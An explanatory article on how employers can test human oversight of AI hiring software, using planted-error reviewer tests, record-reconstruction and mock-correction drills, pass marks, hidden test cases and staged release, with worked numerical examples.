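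Twenty decisions are more informative here than in the reviewer test. If the system doesn't store the prompt, the prompt is probably missing from every record, and the outsider will discover this from the first one. Rare gaps are harder to find, because even if the outsider reconstructs all 20 decisions, the true share that can be reconstructed could be as low as 84%. The sample should therefore include unusual cases, such as an application that arrived by email or one that a reviewer reopened.

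The employer could also wait a month after the reviewer test before holding the drill, preferably until the vendor has updated part of the system. The delay makes the drill a better test, because a decision is easier to reconstruct while the version that made it is still running and the temporary files haven't been deleted.

### Rehearsing a correction

Food companies hold mock recalls, in which they trace a harmless batch as though it were contaminated. An employer can run a similar test by planting a fault in a copy of its decision system that can't affect real people. A tester files a complaint for an invented applicant through the public form or address, and staff use the copy to handle it as they would any other complaint. The table shows how long each step might take.

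| Step | Working days in an invented drill |
|---|---:|
| The complaint reaches someone who can act on it | 2 |
| That person finds the record and the cause | 1 |
| Staff correct every copy of the data and recalculate the score | 1 |
| Staff list everyone else affected | 3 |
| The vendor restores the previous version | 6 |
| Staff send letters to test addresses | 1 |
| Total | 14 |

If this employer usually settles its interview list after ten working days, the correction arrives too late. Listing the affected people while the vendor works on the old version would save three days, which isn't enough. The main problem is the six days the vendor takes, and the employer can negotiate a shorter deadline before it signs the contract. It can also have a person review the CVs at risk of the error from day 3, when it knows the cause, instead of waiting for the repair.

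The tester can score the tracing step exactly. Suppose 12 of 300 stored applications went through the planted fault, and the staff list 20 people, 11 of them affected. The nine unaffected people add about half an hour of reading. Missing the twelfth affected applicant is a bigger problem, because she would never hear about the mistake. The employer should find out why the search missed her. Perhaps her CV went through the same parser under another version number.

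To test the rollback, staff restore the earlier version and its cutoff, run 50 stored cases and compare the results with those the version originally gave. With a language model, some differences are normal, so the employer needs to know beforehand how much the model's results vary between runs.

Somebody also has to be able to stop the system in the meantime. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) includes among its audit questions whether a system halts properly when there is a problem. ICO suggests having a fallback and agreeing how long it will be used while developers repair the system, and EDPS wants operators to be able to stop the whole system without fear of reprisals. A good time to test this is when the administrator is on leave, because a written procedure is of little use if nobody else has the password.

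### Pass marks

The employer should set its pass marks before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, if the launch is close, it may pass a group that finds only 55% of the errors. Someone responsible for the quality of hiring should set the marks, not the vendor or the manager who promised the launch date. Reviewers can say what is realistic, and workers' representatives can say which mistakes matter to applicants and staff. Green proposes that government agencies publish their evidence and get approval through a participatory review. A private employer probably won't go that far, but it could show its works council the results.

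| Part | Example pass mark | Result that should delay launch whatever the average |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | They find 70% of all errors and at least half of each kind, and wrongly change at most 10% of right outputs | They leave most low-scoring files unopened, or their overrides don't take effect |
| Records | The outsider fully reconstructs 19 of 20 decisions | The records lead the outsider to the wrong cause |
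| Correction | Staff finish before the employer normally settles its interviews, and trace everyone affected | Nobody on duty can stop the system |

No study shows that 70% is the right figure. An employer can choose one by deciding how many wrongly rejected applicants it is acceptable for reviewers to miss. If the system rejects 50 qualified applicants and reviewers look at every rejection, a catch rate of 70% leaves 15 of the 50 rejected, and a rate of 50% leaves 25.

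The limit on wrongly changed outputs depends on how often the system is wrong in normal use. Suppose the estimate from a shadow run is 50 mistakes in 1,000 outputs. Reviewers who find 70% of mistakes and wrongly change 10% of correct outputs will correct 35 mistakes and introduce 95. If all these overrides move rejected applicants forward to interview, and the employer considers finding one qualified applicant worth three unnecessary interviews, the overrides are still slightly worthwhile, because the 35 corrections are worth 105 unnecessary interviews and the reviewers add 95.

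Weak groups of reviewers can pass a small test too easily. Reviewers whose true catch rate is 60% have about a 25% chance of finding at least 14 of 20 independent errors, but only about a 2.5% chance of finding at least 70 of 100. If they can take the small test three times, their chance of passing at least once rises to 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%. If a group fails, the employer should therefore change something before retesting it, and use new cases.

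An organisation shouldn't rely on good reviewers to make up for a bad system. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly shouldn't go into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks. A recruiter who catches 18 of 20 planted errors has shown that she is good at her job. If those errors resemble the ones the software makes in practice, the test has also shown that the software kept producing errors for her to catch.

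### Why live results may differ

Reviewers usually know they are being tested, so they try harder. During the test, they also have no phone calls, impatient managers or other vacancies to deal with. The biggest difference from normal work may be that a test contains many more mistakes.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. According to the paper, when targets were rare, people were more reluctant to report one, so they also raised fewer false alarms. They looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that an image contained no target. Reading a CV is different from searching an X-ray, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to recruitment, but a recruiter who hasn't seen a mistake for two weeks has similar reasons to stop looking.

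The reviewers who found 70% of errors and wrongly changed 10% of right outputs might become more cautious about overriding, without getting any worse at telling good outputs from bad. They might then find 50% of errors and wrongly change about 3.6% of right outputs. In 1,000 outputs with 50 mistakes, they would correct 25 and introduce about 34. If correcting a mistake counts three times as much as introducing one, their net score rises from 10 to about 41, even though ten more qualified people stay rejected. So a lower catch rate after launch doesn't always mean that reviewers have become careless. To tell, the employer also needs to know how often they change right outputs.

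Reviewers' behaviour can also change over several months. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their earlier habits. An experiment in the first month would have overstated the tool's lasting effect. Recruiters could just as easily drift the other way, towards accepting whatever the system recommends.

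### Hidden cases after launch

Employers can keep testing reviewers without telling them which cases are tests, as airports do with security screeners. The EDPS recommends this method as a model for overseeing automated decisions, partly because screeners get immediate feedback on the threats they find and miss. Recruiters seldom find out when they have wrongly rejected someone, so such feedback may be even more useful to them.

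If a reviewer handles 200 applications a week and one in 50 is a planted case, she sees four planted cases a week. After five weeks she has seen 20, as many as in the original test, and has spent about an hour on them. The employer should tell staff that planted cases exist without saying which they are.

The planted applicants mustn't affect real ones. If the top 50 go forward and a planted applicant comes 12th, the real person who would have been 50th drops to 51st, so the software has to leave planted applicants out of the ranking. The planted applicants also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that the projected images sometimes look unrealistic, which could make them less effective. A recruiter will soon recognise planted CVs if they all have the same tidy style or if none of the applicants is on LinkedIn.

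A more serious objection is that people who feel watched may become less willing to disagree with the system. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns of this chilling effect. Staff in the Polish employment service learned that the system recorded every correction, and they rarely made any for fear of punishment. Airports use planted threats to identify weak screeners, and an employer can't ignore a recruiter who misses nearly every error. But the employer could promise in writing to use the first few months of results only to improve the screen, the instructions and the training. It should also examine wrongly accepted outputs as closely as overrides.

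Planted cases test only for errors that someone thought to plant. To find others, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the decisions in which the reviewer agreed with the system. EDPS gives 10% of decision logs as an example. A 10% sample of the 750 rejections in the earlier vacancy would contain 75 files, about five of them false rejections. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also recommends examining near misses, the quality of overrides, and whether reviewers were actually able to change outcomes.

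### Staged release and retesting

An employer can limit the harm from problems the test missed by introducing the system gradually. It might start with one type of job and delay rejection emails for a week so that a second person can read a sample before they go out. EDPS criticises sampling because it usually finds mistakes only after they have done harm, but the delay largely removes that problem. If the results are still good after two or three vacancies, the employer can add another type of job.

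Staged release matters more for AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own. An agent might search for candidates, write to them, and arrange interviews with those who reply. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and that testing them thoroughly would cost most deployers too much. The employer could start by having a person send the messages the agent drafts, and let the agent send them itself once the employer has seen enough drafts.

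Any change to the parser, model, prompt, cutoff or screen can make earlier test results useless. The EDPS advises reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, because an update can make earlier training obsolete. Repeating the full test after every update would be excessive. For a new parser, the employer could test reviewers on ten planted parsing errors and reconstruct five decisions. It should repeat the full test when it adopts a new model or when the workload rises sharply, and test new recruiters before they review alone.

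### What a small employer can afford

The full test takes roughly 80 hours of work, or two weeks for one person. The five reviewers need 30 hours between them, preparing and checking the cases might take another 30, and the two drills could add 20. That is a reasonable amount of work for an employer that screens 50,000 applications a year, and Ema and colleagues recommend matching the effort and cost of an audit to the risk.

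An employer with five vacancies a year and 60 applicants for each could read all 300 applications in 15 hours, at three minutes each. If it can't afford to test the system, it can probably do without it, or use it only to sort applications that a person will read anyway.

Small employers that still want the software can try a shorter test with 20 files and five planted errors. A score of zero is a clear warning, because a recruiter who normally finds half of such errors has only a 3% chance of missing all five. A good score means much less, because finding four of five is compatible with a true rate between 38% and 96%. The drills are easier to shorten. In an afternoon, one person can file a mock complaint, ask a colleague to reconstruct the decision, and call the vendor to ask how to turn the system off.

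Vendors could do much of the preparation by supplying test cases with planted errors and a practice copy of the dashboard. They know which errors their products make and could spread the cost over hundreds of customers. But they would benefit from choosing errors that are easy to spot, so a professional body or a group of customers should write some of the cases.
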